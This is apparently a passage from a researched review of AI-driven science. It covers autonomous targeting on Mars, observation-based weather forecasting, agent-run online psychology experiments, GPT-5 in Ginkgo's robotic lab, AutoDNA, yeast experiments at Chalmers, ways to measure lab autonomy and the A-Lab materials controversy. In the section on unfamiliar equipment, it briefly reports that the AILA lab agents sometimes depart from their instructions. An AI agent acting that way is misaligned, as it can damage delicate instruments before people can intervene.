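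*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that the AEGIS software selected the most desired material more than 93% of the time over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without intelligent targeting. "Desired" refers to the preferences of the mission's scientists. The result shows that AEGIS applies those preferences reliably, but it cannot show whether the software passed over a rock that would have surprised them.

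NASA JPL counted 54 uses of AEGIS in its first year, often while the ground team was out of contact. Scientists still chose most of ChemCam's targets. The software mainly filled hours when the rover would otherwise have measured nothing or fired at whatever happened to be in front of it.

### Forecasts straight from observations

In weather forecasting, the AI system does not choose what to observe. For a conventional forecast, weather agencies estimate the current state of the whole atmosphere by combining observations with an earlier forecast, and a computer then simulates the physics from that estimate. Most AI weather models replace the simulation but still start from the agencies' estimate. *Aardvark weather* (2024) describes a system that turns observations directly into forecasts, without the agencies' estimate or the physics simulation.

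Aardvark had a lower root mean squared error than operational forecasts for several variables and lead times on a global grid with points 1.41° apart, or about 157 kilometres at the equator. It used about a tenth of the observations available to the operational systems. However, root mean squared error favours smooth forecasts. It penalises a forecast twice for placing a sharp storm 200 kilometres from its true position, once where the storm was and once where the forecast put it, but penalises a forecast with no storm only once.

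Aardvark also produced forecasts for individual stations, with lower errors than a full operational system at several lead times. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) used the released model and could not reproduce the published station scores. The developers had released the fully tuned version for only one lead time, so the published scores may still be correct, but they lack outside confirmation.

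These forecasts also depend on people more than the phrase "raw observations" suggests. Aardvark's inputs come from weather stations, ships, balloons and satellites, with satellites supplying about 95% of the data by volume. Meteorological and space agencies decided where to put these instruments. Their archived data had already been processed before Aardvark used it, and crew members made some of the ship reports by hand. Aardvark does not rely on conventional models when it makes a forecast, but it was trained partly on reconstructions of past weather that such models had helped to produce.

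A weather forecast can be checked against what instruments later record. However, the forecast and the check can share an error. If a station reads a degree too warm, a model trained to predict its readings will learn to forecast a degree too warm, and the station's later readings will confirm the forecast.

### Experiments on people over the internet

Many psychology experiments run entirely on the web, so an agent can take new measurements of people without a robot. In *Closing the empirical loop* (first titled *Virtuous Machines*), Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) built a system of more than 50 agents that devised hypotheses, calculated how many participants they needed and prepared a study on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The agents then analysed the data and wrote three manuscripts. Each manuscript took about 17 hours and cost $114 on average, excluding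 about $4,500 in payments to participants.

The study recruited 288 people and obtained usable data from 277. Participants completed tests of visual memory and mental rotation, and a questionnaire about how vivid their mental images are. In the first study, the precision of people's visual memory did not correlate with how well they mentally rotated objects.

The researchers gave the system the two tests and the questionnaire, already programmed and validated, and obtained approval from an ethics committee. They also checked the recruitment settings, launched the study by hand and kept two experimenters on duty to monitor messages from participants. Wehr and colleagues say the system could have launched the study itself with a single command. That is probably true, but the system had not shown that it could build a valid memory test. Several of the researchers work for Explore Science, which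 owns the system.

All three manuscripts also used the same data, so a fault in the memory test would have affected all of them, and comparing their results could not have revealed it. The agents had calculated that the third study needed 566 participants, about twice as many as it had, so its failure to find more than negligible relationships is weak evidence that none exist. Expert reviewers also found record-keeping errors. One manuscript gave different numbers of participants in different sections, and another gave the same threshold as both 70%, the value planned in advance, and 65%.

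In June 2026, two groups reported systems that go further, with agents that redesign the experiment after each round of results. In *AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), agents studied which sequences of coin flips people consider more random. For each round, an agent proposed 100 to 300 pairs of sequences, and the software kept those with the highest expected information gain about the competing theories. The agents built the web page, recruited 40 people and had their answers within 25 to 48 minutes. The agents then proposed new theories and started another round.

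In two of three separate runs, each with three rounds, the final theory predicted people's choices clearly better than four theories adapted from the literature. In the third run, it was only slightly better. The researchers supplied those four theories, a strict template for the web page and the consent form. They also accidentally left two contradictory templates in the agents' instructions, one of which did not randomise which side of the screen each sequence appeared on. The researchers read the code and confirmed that the agents had used the correct template every time.

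Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, studied how people choose between two options that experts have rated. In one setting their system ran ten online studies with 250 participants, and its prediction error fell to about a tenth of its initial value over five cycles. The system also proposed that differences between ratings matter less to people as the ratings get higher. A preregistered study confirmed this with new participants, so the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke of the first samples, though a bias in the task itself would have affected both groups.

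General-purpose agents without purpose-built software had done much worse in 2025. AI Digest's *Research Robots* describes a group of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, that were given their own computers and two weeks to run an experiment on people. They recruited 39 participants but left out the experimental condition, so they had nothing to compare. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a summary written by a language model, they needed 126 responses, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block programs, hindered recruitment.

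An agent could avoid recruiting people by asking a language model to answer as a participant would. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) warn in *HumanStudy-Bench* that the behaviour of these simulated participants is often unstable and depends heavily on how the researcher sets them up. Simulation can help rehearse an experiment, but it produces no new observations of people.

The human participants in these studies are mostly subjects, like those in AutoRA's experiments. In the questionnaire about mental images, they were also observers. No instrument can yet measure how vivid a person's mental image is, so the participants had to observe and report this themselves.

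### Where remote observation stops

All these systems work with instruments that people chose. BTSbot can request a spectrum of a source that ZTF has photographed, but cannot find a supernova in a part of the sky that ZTF does not cover. AEGIS can aim a laser but cannot turn over a rock to see what is underneath, and Aardvark cannot aim its instruments at all.

People also control access. Few observatories accept urgent requests from programs, and Rehemtulla and colleagues argue that automated systems must show that they waste little telescope time before more observatories will do so. Websites block automated visitors, and ethics committees decide which experiments may go ahead. Better software could ease the observatories' concern, but an ethics committee's role does not depend on how well the software works, so it belongs with what Musslick and colleagues call goal-related bounds.

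Many things have no sensor near them. No public feed records, for example, whether a particular cellar is damp or a village well has started to taste of metal. To find out, an agent would have to get an instrument installed or pay somebody to check in person.

Missing observations can also mislead, because an unrecorded event looks much like one that did not happen. ZTF's alerts help by including a 30-day history of the times the camera imaged the same spot and detected nothing. Ordinary web sources rarely keep such a history. If an agent searches the news for floods on a small river and finds none, it cannot tell whether the water stayed low or nobody was measuring it.

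## How robotic laboratories produce data, and what people still do

A laboratory often has to make the thing it measures. This means preparing the ingredients, mixing them in the right amounts, keeping them at the right temperature and carrying them to an instrument, and a mistake at any step changes the data. Robots now do much of this work. How much people still do is harder to establish, because those who claim a laboratory is autonomous often describe the human work in only a sentence.

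In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks released *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a study by Smith, Wong and colleagues. The researchers connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston to work on *cell-free protein synthesis*, a way of making proteins without living cells. The method uses *lysate*, the contents of broken-up bacteria, which can still build proteins. DNA specifies which protein to build, and the mixture also needs salts, energy sources and chemical building blocks. GPT-5 had to find the mixture that made a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. The protein glows, so a plate reader can measure how much each mixture produced.

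### From a plate design to a measurement

GPT-5 designed its experiments a plate at a time. A plate has 384 tiny wells. Each design covered 78 mixtures with four replicates of each, which takes 312 wells, and three columns of wells held samples of the protein at known concentrations. That leaves 24 wells, enough room for the positive and negative controls. Each plate went through the following cycle:

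1. GPT-5 writes a file that lists the reagents and volumes for every well.
2. Software checks the file against a *schema*, a formal description of what a valid design must contain. The schema covers the plate's layout and controls, the number of replicates, and whether each reagent is in stock and within its permitted volume. Other software turns designs that pass into instructions for the robots.
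3. Several machines fill the wells to a total of 20 microlitres. They include an acoustic dispenser, which uses sound to move very small droplets.
4. A plate reader takes an early fluorescence reading to confirm that the known samples are present and that the lysate went in.
5. The plate goes into an incubator at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours.
6. A second plate reader measures the final fluorescence. Software fits a curve to the known samples, leaving out outliers, and uses it to convert each reading into grams of protein per litre.
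7. The results go back to GPT-5, which analyses them, writes a notebook entry and designs the next round.

The fifth stage varied more than the list shows. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. Others had six hours with shaking, depending on which incubator was free. In the first three rounds GPT-5 received only the protein yields, so it could not have told a better mixture from one that had only incubated for longer. Later it also received the actual incubation times, the raw fluorescence, the control results, the reagents' lot numbers and a record of dispensing errors, all of which had been part of the data's provenance from the start.

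### Six steps in six months

Smith and colleagues number the rounds from 0 to 5.

| Step | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 began with no examples or earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra reagents, many of them GPT-5's suggestions |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis software, fuller data, a rival group's paper, better DNA and lysate |
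| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as Step 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A scoring guide, written by experts, for selecting designs |

The plates in the six steps add up to 480, the total Smith and colleagues report. The mixtures add up to 28,008, but they report 29,527. They do not explain the difference, though some of the figures for single steps may count only mixtures whose results reached GPT-5. Over the same six months, the laboratory ran more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, including work outside the six steps, and produced almost 150,000 data points.

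The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the previous best, which a group led by Olsen had published in August 2025. Results improved sharply in Step 3, but too many things changed at once to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's new tools and how much from the better materials that Ginkgo's staff had made. Before it received the Olsen group's paper, GPT-5 had already proposed several ingredients that turned out to be central to that group's savings, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA.

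### The people behind the plates

Smith and colleagues describe human intervention as "primarily limited to" preparing, loading and unloading reagents and consumables. Their list of contributions credits eight people with preparing materials and moving them on and off the robots, eight with making batches of lysate, five with making stock solutions, and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely, though some people are named under more than one task. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the protocols that controlled the robots. Smith and colleagues chose not to have GPT-5 write them, so that it would work on the biology rather than on debugging.

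Two people made the protein standard, the purified protein used to prepare the samples of known concentration. They calculated its concentration from how strongly it absorbed ultraviolet light, and every yield in the study depends on that figure. If the standard had been a tenth weaker than labeled, all the yields would have come out about a tenth too high. GPT-5 would still have ranked the mixtures correctly, because the error would have raised every yield by the same proportion, but the comparison with another laboratory's yields would have been wrong.

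Staff also had to deal with unreliable dispensing. GPT-5's early notebook entries described too much variation between replicates on the same plate. The *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, was above 40%. The staff diluted some stock solutions so that the acoustic dispenser could transfer them more accurately, and changed others that tended to form solid particles. They tested the new solutions by hand. Afterwards, the median coefficient of variation for a plate was 17%.

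With four replicates, the uncertainty of a mixture's average is half its coefficient of variation, so this uncertainty fell from more than 20% to about 8.5%. Before the repair, GPT-5 would have had trouble recognising a mixture that was 15% better than its neighbour. GPT-5 could notice the scatter from the returned numbers, but it could not tell from them that something was settling at the bottom of a bottle.

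People also had to obtain the new reagents. GPT-5 proposed more than 20, and the staff bought those they could find, but most of the enzymes it proposed were not for sale. According to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), two of Ginkgo's founders stress that people are still needed to supply the right questions and constraints. Ginkgo sells laboratory automation, so its founders had little commercial reason to understate what the system could do. The report notes that the study had not been peer reviewed. All the study's authors work or have worked for Ginkgo or OpenAI, which funded it.

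### Where the 40% saving comes from

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. For the earlier mixture, Smith and colleagues divided $1,676 by 2.4 grams to get $698. Their own best mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram, so a litre of it cost about $1,280. It was therefore 23% cheaper per litre and yielded 27% more protein:

$$\frac{0.77}{1.27} \approx 0.60$$

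GPT-5 accounts for only part of the drop in cost per litre. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the earlier mixture's cost. That mixture contained 30% lysate, while the standard protocol in the new study used 25% and also cut the concentration of DNA by about 40%. The protocol fixed both amounts, so GPT-5 does not seem to have chosen them. It chose the other ingredients, whose cost fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein, which is $34 of the $276 saved. However, using less lysate and DNA lowers the cost per gram only if the yield stays high enough, and GPT-5's choices helped to raise the yield.

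The measurements behind the 40% came from 2-millilitre tubes, which Olsen's group had also used and which let in more oxygen than the robots' usual plates. After Step 3, the robots re-tested the best mixtures in plates with 96 larger wells, and people re-tested them in tubes by hand. Smith and colleagues do not say whether robots or people ran the tube tests for the final table. The only tube tests they clearly attribute to either were done by hand, so the 40% probably came from manual work too.

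| Mixture | Cost per gram, tubes | Yield in tubes (g/L) | Yield in 384-well plates (g/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen's group | $698 | 2.39 | about 0.25 |
| Cheapest in tubes | $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| Most balanced | $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |
| Highest yield in plates | $466 | 2.77 | 0.78 |

The same mixture yielded about ten times as much protein in a tube as in one of the robots' small wells. At the lower yield, its protein would have cost roughly $4,400 per gram. The mixtures also ranked differently in plates. Of the six finalists, the one that made protein most cheaply in tubes had the lowest yield in 384-well plates. Six mixtures are too few to establish how well yields in plates predict yields in tubes, especially because all six did well in tubes and the replicates in plates varied a great deal. The robotic search found good candidates, but it could not have identified the cheapest one from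 the plate results alone.

The claim that an autonomous laboratory cut costs by 40% combines a robotic search with a comparison that people probably had to carry out by hand. If anything, the manual testing makes the saving more credible, because a person with a tube and a shaking incubator makes different errors from a robot with an acoustic dispenser.

A larger weakness is that the $698 comes from the other group's published figures. Lysate varies from batch to batch, and each laboratory has its own standard and plate reader. Making both mixtures side by side with the same lysate would have removed those differences. It is also uncertain how well the recipe works for other products. When Smith and colleagues used one of their best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, six were plentiful enough to see on a standard gel, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

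### Two plates that passed the checks

Smith and colleagues found basic design flaws in two of the 480 plates, both only after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 had changed the volume of a buffer required in every well to make room for other reagents, and the wells ended up with more than 20 microlitres. The schema had no rule against this, so the staff added one. In the other, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. Every well on that plate contained only glucose and ribose and produced no protein.

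Two in 480 is a low rate, but it includes only errors that got past the schema and that somebody noticed. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the laboratory needed because some failed validation. The unit error was also easy to see, since an entire plate came back empty. If the error had instead halved the volume of one reagent, the plate would have contained 78 plausible but disappointing mixtures, and GPT-5 might have drawn the wrong conclusion about that reagent. A schema can establish that robots can carry out a design, but not that the design is the experiment GPT-5 meant to run.

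A second language model, told to act as a principal investigator, reviewed and scored the designs in Steps 0 to 2. The better designs did not clearly receive higher scores, and the results kept improving in Steps 3 and 4 without scoring.

### AutoDNA's longer chain of machines

Ginkgo's robots repeated one procedure hundreds of times, while AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, carries out long sequences of different procedures. Wu, Wang and colleagues described an early version in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025), and *Nature* published the finished work in November 2026.

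At Ginkgo, people wrote the robots' protocols. In AutoDNA, a user types a request in ordinary language. One agent plans the experiment, another searches the literature and a third checks which reagents are in stock. A programming agent then writes the code for the instruments, and a further agent schedules and runs it and reports the results to the planner. The programming agent reads an instrument's technical documentation and turns its functions into small commands with plain-language descriptions, which Wu and colleagues call *atomic services*. For example, a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, has one command to set the temperature and another to start. Without these commands, the agent could produce only a vague outline that no machine could run.

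Wu and colleagues first tried AutoDNA on a genetic test that makes a sample fluoresce if it contains a particular DNA sequence. The agent's first program left out a transfer of reagents and would have heated and measured empty wells. The agent found the omission by checking the instrument descriptions and corrected it before anything ran. Without being told to, it also closed the tubes before heating them, the sort of detail that even experts can overlook, according to the evaluation of another multi-agent system, *AutoLabs*. On eight samples, AutoDNA and a person working by hand agreed about which were positive. The user had supplied the threshold for a positive result, so the test did not show whether AutoDNA could set one.

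In a harder task, AutoDNA improved a method for building DNA one letter at a time with an enzyme. It changed the washing buffer, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of several ingredients. The share of strands that gained the right letter at each step rose from 93% to 98%. Because the losses multiply, fewer than one in 1,000 strands of 100 letters would be complete at 93% per step, compared with about 13% at 98%. The system then tried to shorten the reaction, but stopped when the yield fell slightly. Gel analysis of the product gave an average of 97.7% per step. Sequencing, which has different sources of error, found missing letters at a rate of 2.35%, close to the 2.3% implied by the gel result.

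The most demanding test was to store digital data in DNA and read it back. AutoDNA had to encode a file as a sequence of letters, make the DNA, store it, sequence it and decode the result. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026), a Japanese account of the *Nature* paper, reports that this took 11,382 equipment operations and recovered the data without error. The 2025 version needed just over 9,300. If each operation succeeded 99.9% of the time, a run of 11,382 would still have about 11 failures on average, so a system like AutoDNA needs ways to recover from faults as well as accurate machines.

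Data storage is also unusually easy to check, because the correct output is the original file, which is known exactly in advance. A laboratory that measures an unknown quantity has no such reference. Comparing the files can still miss mistakes made along the way, because DNA storage usually relies on many copies and error-correcting codes, which can hide them.

Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports that people only have to restock reagents and service the hardware. It also reports that AutoDNA identified and confirmed a cancer mutation that doctors had already detected. 中村 cautions that AutoDNA ran particular experiments in a facility that people had already prepared for them.

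### Living yeast at Chalmers

A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden experiments on living yeast, as Adam did, whereas Ginkgo's mixtures and AutoDNA's strands of DNA were not alive. Ross King, who led the work on Adam, is one of the system's developers. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system searches a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast for patterns and turns those patterns into hypotheses, such as that cells with less arginine, an amino acid, resist caffeine better. Agents based on language models design the experiments. Robots grow the yeast with a harmful substance, a nutrient or both, and record its growth. A mass spectrometer then measures the chemicals inside the cells.

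In the caffeine experiment, arginine alone reduced growth by 2.5% for each millimole per litre, and caffeine alone reduced it by 53%. Together they reduced it by 19% per millimole more than their separate effects would predict. Alanine, another amino acid, was the negative control and had a smaller effect.

The system's hypotheses concerned the amount of a substance inside the cell, but the robots could change only the liquid outside, so the system had to test whether its interventions had worked. When they added glutamate, the amount inside the cells did not rise, perhaps because the yeast converted it into something else. The added glutamate did make the yeast more sensitive to spermine, as the system had predicted, but not by raising glutamate inside the cells. If the laboratory had measured only growth, the result would have looked like a straightforward success.

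For three of the nine hypotheses, the effect on growth was in the predicted direction and specific to the nutrient. Only the test of the caffeine hypothesis also showed the expected rise inside the cells. The system evaluated the ninth hypothesis without a new experiment, because its database already held the relevant results from an earlier negative control. It had derived another hypothesis from the results of an earlier experiment. Brunnsåker and colleagues name different source experiments for it in their text and their table, and the chemicals involved suggest that the text is right. The machine-readable records should make this small slip easy to resolve.

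Brunnsåker and colleagues report that people prepared stock solutions and reference samples, occasionally moved plates between machines, carried scripts and data between computers that were not networked, and reviewed proposed experiments for safety. A person can carry a file without changing the observations in it, but might deliver the wrong file or an old version. Connecting the computers to a network would remove the need to carry files. Brunnsåker and colleagues think that agents could eventually take over the safety review too, though a laboratory may still want a person to be responsible for it.

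### How to measure a laboratory's autonomy

Several groups have proposed levels of laboratory autonomy. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* sets out six, partly modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. A single level can hide differences between tasks, since a laboratory may analyse its own data very well while people fill every bottle. R&D World's *A new roadmap for automation in synthetic biology* describes a grid that avoids this problem by rating method, analysis and hypothesis separately, each as assisted, partly automated or fully automated. On this grid, the GPT-5 study is close to fully automated in analysis but only partly automated in method. These ratings still depend on judgement, and three simpler measures would make claims easier to compare.

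*Interventions per operation* is the number of times a person had to act, divided by the number of things the system did. In the flow-chemistry campaign of La Agente Óptima, the operator sent 69 messages during 23 experiments, or three per experiment. The result depends heavily on what counts as an operation. AutoDNA's developers count single actions by instruments, while Smith and colleagues count plates. If each of the 312 test wells on a plate received ten separate reagents, one plate would involve more than 3,000 transfers, and the same laboratory would look thousands of times more autonomous by one count than by the other. Reports should also count scheduled restocking separately from emergency repairs, because restocking is predictable labour, while repairs show what the system cannot handle.

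*Unassisted running time* is how long the system works between human actions. It is easy to understand but also easy to inflate, because a plate that sits in an incubator overnight adds 20 hours during which not much can go wrong. Speed is a separate measure. AutoDNA cut one set of experiments from about 24 hours to under seven by running similar procedures in parallel, but that doesn't show how often it needed help.

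*Range of tasks* is how many kinds of experiment the system can do without people reprogramming it. Jiang et al. (2026) tested a system called ProtoPilot on 294 tasks in molecular and synthetic biology, derived from 98 established protocols. Testing this many tasks supports a claim of generality better than one impressive demonstration does, provided that the system physically carries out the tasks and doesn't just write plausible instructions.

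| System | Work done | What people did meanwhile | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | 480 plates in six months | Made and loaded materials, repaired stock solutions, monitored remotely, tested tubes | One kind of reaction, mostly one protein |
| AutoDNA | 11,382 equipment operations in the storage test | Restocked and serviced the equipment | Making, copying and reading DNA, and genetic tests |
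| Chalmers | Eight new experiments, and one answer from stored data | Made stock solutions, moved some plates and files, reviewed safety | Effects of nutrients and harmful substances on yeast |

These figures are not enough to rank the systems by independence. The main text of the GPT-5 study does not report how often people intervened, how many hours they worked, or the longest period the system ran without help. The study's 480 plates in six months, or between two and three a day, measure output rather than independence. Brunnsåker and colleagues call their plate transfers "occasional", which could mean once a day or once a month. The two news accounts of AutoDNA list the chores left to people but not how often people did them. A log of the time, reason and length of every human action would supply the missing information, and laboratories that already record each movement of a robot arm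 could keep one with little extra work.

Even a perfect score would not show that the data are right. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts how A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, had to correct its 2023 claim of dozens of new materials after outside researchers questioned it.

### What remains hard

Delays do more harm when the material is alive. Ginkgo's staff could keep lysate at −80 °C until the robots needed it, but a growing culture keeps changing while a blocked machine sits idle. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, gradual drift, mixed-up samples and failures that trigger no alarm among the problems of automating biology. Any of these can occur without leaving a gap in the data. For example, a contaminated well still produces a growth curve.

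Engineers are extending automation to more organisms. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has a new platform for running many growth experiments on microbes that live without oxygen (PNNL, 2026). Animals are harder to handle than microbes, vary more and need daily care. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* predicts that highly automated research on animals and people will come eventually, but more slowly than in chemistry. Part of the delay would come from needing someone's permission for procedures such as operating on a mouse, even once a robot could perform them.

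Unfamiliar equipment is another obstacle. AutoDNA's agents learned their instruments from written documentation, but manuals rarely cover the quirks of an individual machine. Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi built an agent called AILA to operate an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip. Setting up the microscope for a sharp image used to take one of the researchers a whole day, and AILA does it in seven to ten minutes, according to NDTV's *IIT Delhi Researchers Develop AI Agent Capable Of Conducting Real Experiments*. The researchers also found that models that answer theoretical questions well can struggle to make quick adjustments on a real instrument, and that agents sometimes depart from their instructions. Such departures can damage a delicate instrument before anyone can intervene.

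Repair may be the last of these jobs to be automated. When a heater is busy, AutoDNA can send the sample to a thermal cycler instead. This substitution will also keep the experiment going if the heater is broken, but somebody still has to fix the heater. Finding the fault is often the difficult part, because the evidence lies outside the data. Ginkgo's staff had to examine the stock solutions, and in the droplet experiments with La Agente Óptima it took a person to discover that a backlight had moved. More cameras and sensors would give an agent some of this evidence, but engineers would first have to guess which parts of the room to monitor.

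## Turning instrument signals into findings

An automated laboratory can prepare a sample correctly, measure it accurately and still misidentify the substance. At Ginkgo, software needed only a calibration curve to turn fluorescence into a protein yield. Many other instruments return a signal that fits several explanations, and a person or a program has to choose between them. A-Lab, the automated materials laboratory that had to correct its 2023 claims, had difficulty with this step. An agent in Toronto that interprets mass spectrometer data did better in 2026, though on an easier problem.

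### What a diffraction pattern contains

A-Lab identified its products by *X-ray powder diffraction*. The atoms in a crystal form layers at regular distances. X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, which depend on the distance *d* between layers and the wavelength *λ*:

$$\lambda = 2d \sin\theta$$

If the layers are 4.20 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and the X-rays come from a copper source, with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, then *θ* is about 10.6°. Diffractometers plot 2*θ*, the angle by which the beam turns, so the peak appears at 21.1°.

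A powder contains a huge number of tiny crystals pointing in all directions, so every set of layers reflects at once. The diffractometer sweeps through a range of angles and records the intensity at each, which gives a graph with peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms the layers contain, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

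Working out a structure directly from the graph is difficult, because the graph reduces a three-dimensional arrangement to a single line. Chemists therefore usually start from a candidate structure and use a method called *Rietveld refinement*. A program calculates the pattern that the candidate should produce and compares it with the measured pattern at every angle *i*. It then adjusts details such as the spacing of the layers to make the total squared difference as small as possible:

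$$S = \sum_i w_i \left(y_i^{\text{measured}} - y_i^{\text{calculated}}\right)^2$$

The weights *w* give more precise readings more influence. If the powder is a mixture, the program adds the patterns of several candidates and estimates the share of each. It finds a best fit for whatever candidates it receives, even if the real substance is not among them.

Some candidates differ only in how their atoms fill the available positions. Mg₃NiO₄, one of A-Lab's targets, has the same framework as table salt, with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. In an *ordered* version, each metal has its own positions, and layers that contain nickel alternate with layers that don't, which produces a peak at 21.1°. In a *disordered* version, the metals fill the positions at random, so all the layers are alike on average. Reflections from neighbouring layers then cancel at that angle, and the peak disappears.

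This test hardly works for Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, another target. Its tin and antimony ions have 46 electrons each and scatter X-rays almost identically, so the ordered and disordered versions give almost the same pattern. A longer scan would add very little information about which version is in the sample.

### How A-Lab identified its products

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab's attempts to make compounds that its databases listed only as calculations. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed materials, and the team cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. Programs trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it in a diffractometer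 for eight minutes. People loaded powders, cleaned sample holders and could step in when equipment failed. Over a year and a half, the laboratory's stations had an average fault rate of about 3.9%.

A neural network proposed which substances each sample contained. The team had trained it on simulated patterns, with 200 variants of each reference structure to imitate the distortions of real powders. For each measured pattern, the software ran 100 versions of the network, each with half its connections switched off at random. It took the most common answer and used the share of versions that agreed as its confidence. Another program then ran a Rietveld refinement to confirm the answer and estimate the proportions. A-Lab counted the target as obtained if it made up more than half the sample, and otherwise tried another recipe.

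All 100 versions had learned from the same simulated patterns, so they could agree even if the right substance was missing from the training set. A-Lab also had no physical sample of any target to compare against. It simulated each target's pattern from a calculated structure in the same database that had predicted the compound.

A wrong identification could affect later experiments too. A-Lab recorded 88 reactions between pairs of substances and used them to skip recipes whose outcome it could already predict, which cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80%. If the software misidentified a product, it could stop looking for a target too early or rule out a recipe that would have worked.

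*Nature* published the results at the end of November 2023. Chemistry World reported that A-Lab had run about 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 of 58 targets (71%). The paper's original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, implied that the products were new.

### The objections

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, objected soon after publication. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then led a detailed critique. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 products: the 41 reported successes and two more that people had obtained by regrinding and reheating A-Lab's samples. They concluded that none of the 43 was a new material. Seven of the products were only partial successes, with less than half the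 sample consisting of the target. Among the other 36, Leeman and colleagues counted four kinds of error, and many products had more than one:

- For 24 products, the claimed material was an ordered version of a known disordered one, and the data gave no evidence of ordering.
- For 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measurements very badly, often missing strong peaks.
- For eight, the team had fitted a different structure from the one the database predicted.
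- For three, other researchers had already reported the compound.

Mg₃NiO₄ had two of these problems. The database predicted the ordered version, but the team had fitted a disordered one, and the measured pattern has no peak at 21.1°. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide can mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the crystal changes roughly evenly from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. A-Lab's sample had a spacing of 4.203, so nickel's share of the metal was about

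$$\frac{4.214 - 4.203}{4.214 - 4.172} \approx 0.26$$

This is very close to the quarter the recipe called for. The ingredients had evidently combined in the right proportions, but the product was a mixed oxide that chemists had studied for years.

For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, A-Lab's fit left several clear peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could explain all the obvious peaks with two known barium compounds plus the starting ingredients, tin oxide and zirconium oxide, so the reaction had probably not finished.

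For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, A-Lab's scans covered too narrow a range of angles. The ordered version should have a peak at 9.3° that the known disordered version lacks, but the scans started at 10°, so no later analysis of them could show whether that peak was present.

The common fault was to test whether the target fitted without properly testing whether known substances fitted equally well. A good fit is evidence for a new material only if the known alternatives fit worse. The total squared difference *S* is not enough to judge this, because a missing peak sometimes raises it no more than slightly wrong peak shapes do, even though a missing peak can rule out a structure and imperfect shapes often matter little. An experienced chemist therefore looks at where the misfit is as well as how large it is.

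The critique had weaknesses too. Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the measurements from published graphs, did not refit all 43 patterns, and acknowledged that their own fits could be improved. In many cases they showed that a known material explained the data at least as well as the claimed one. That removes the evidence for the new material, but it doesn't prove that A-Lab failed to make it.

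### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley group behind A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he presented further evidence that A-Lab had made compounds with the right ingredients. He also conceded that a human could refine the X-ray data better, and said the paper's aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The evidence about ingredients addresses only part of the criticism, because ordered and disordered Mg₃NiO₄ contain the same elements in the same proportions, and even a perfect chemical analysis could not distinguish them.

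In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* after re-analysing the diffraction patterns by hand. The new analysis, which peer reviewers assessed, supported 36 of 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive because known substances could produce similar patterns. The team also dropped one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which it had included in the software's training data by mistake.

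| Account | Targets | Made | Inconclusive | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | 58 | 41 | none reported | "Novel materials" |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | 58 | 3 | not counted separately | None new |
| Correction, 2026 | 57 | 36 | 4 | New to the platform |

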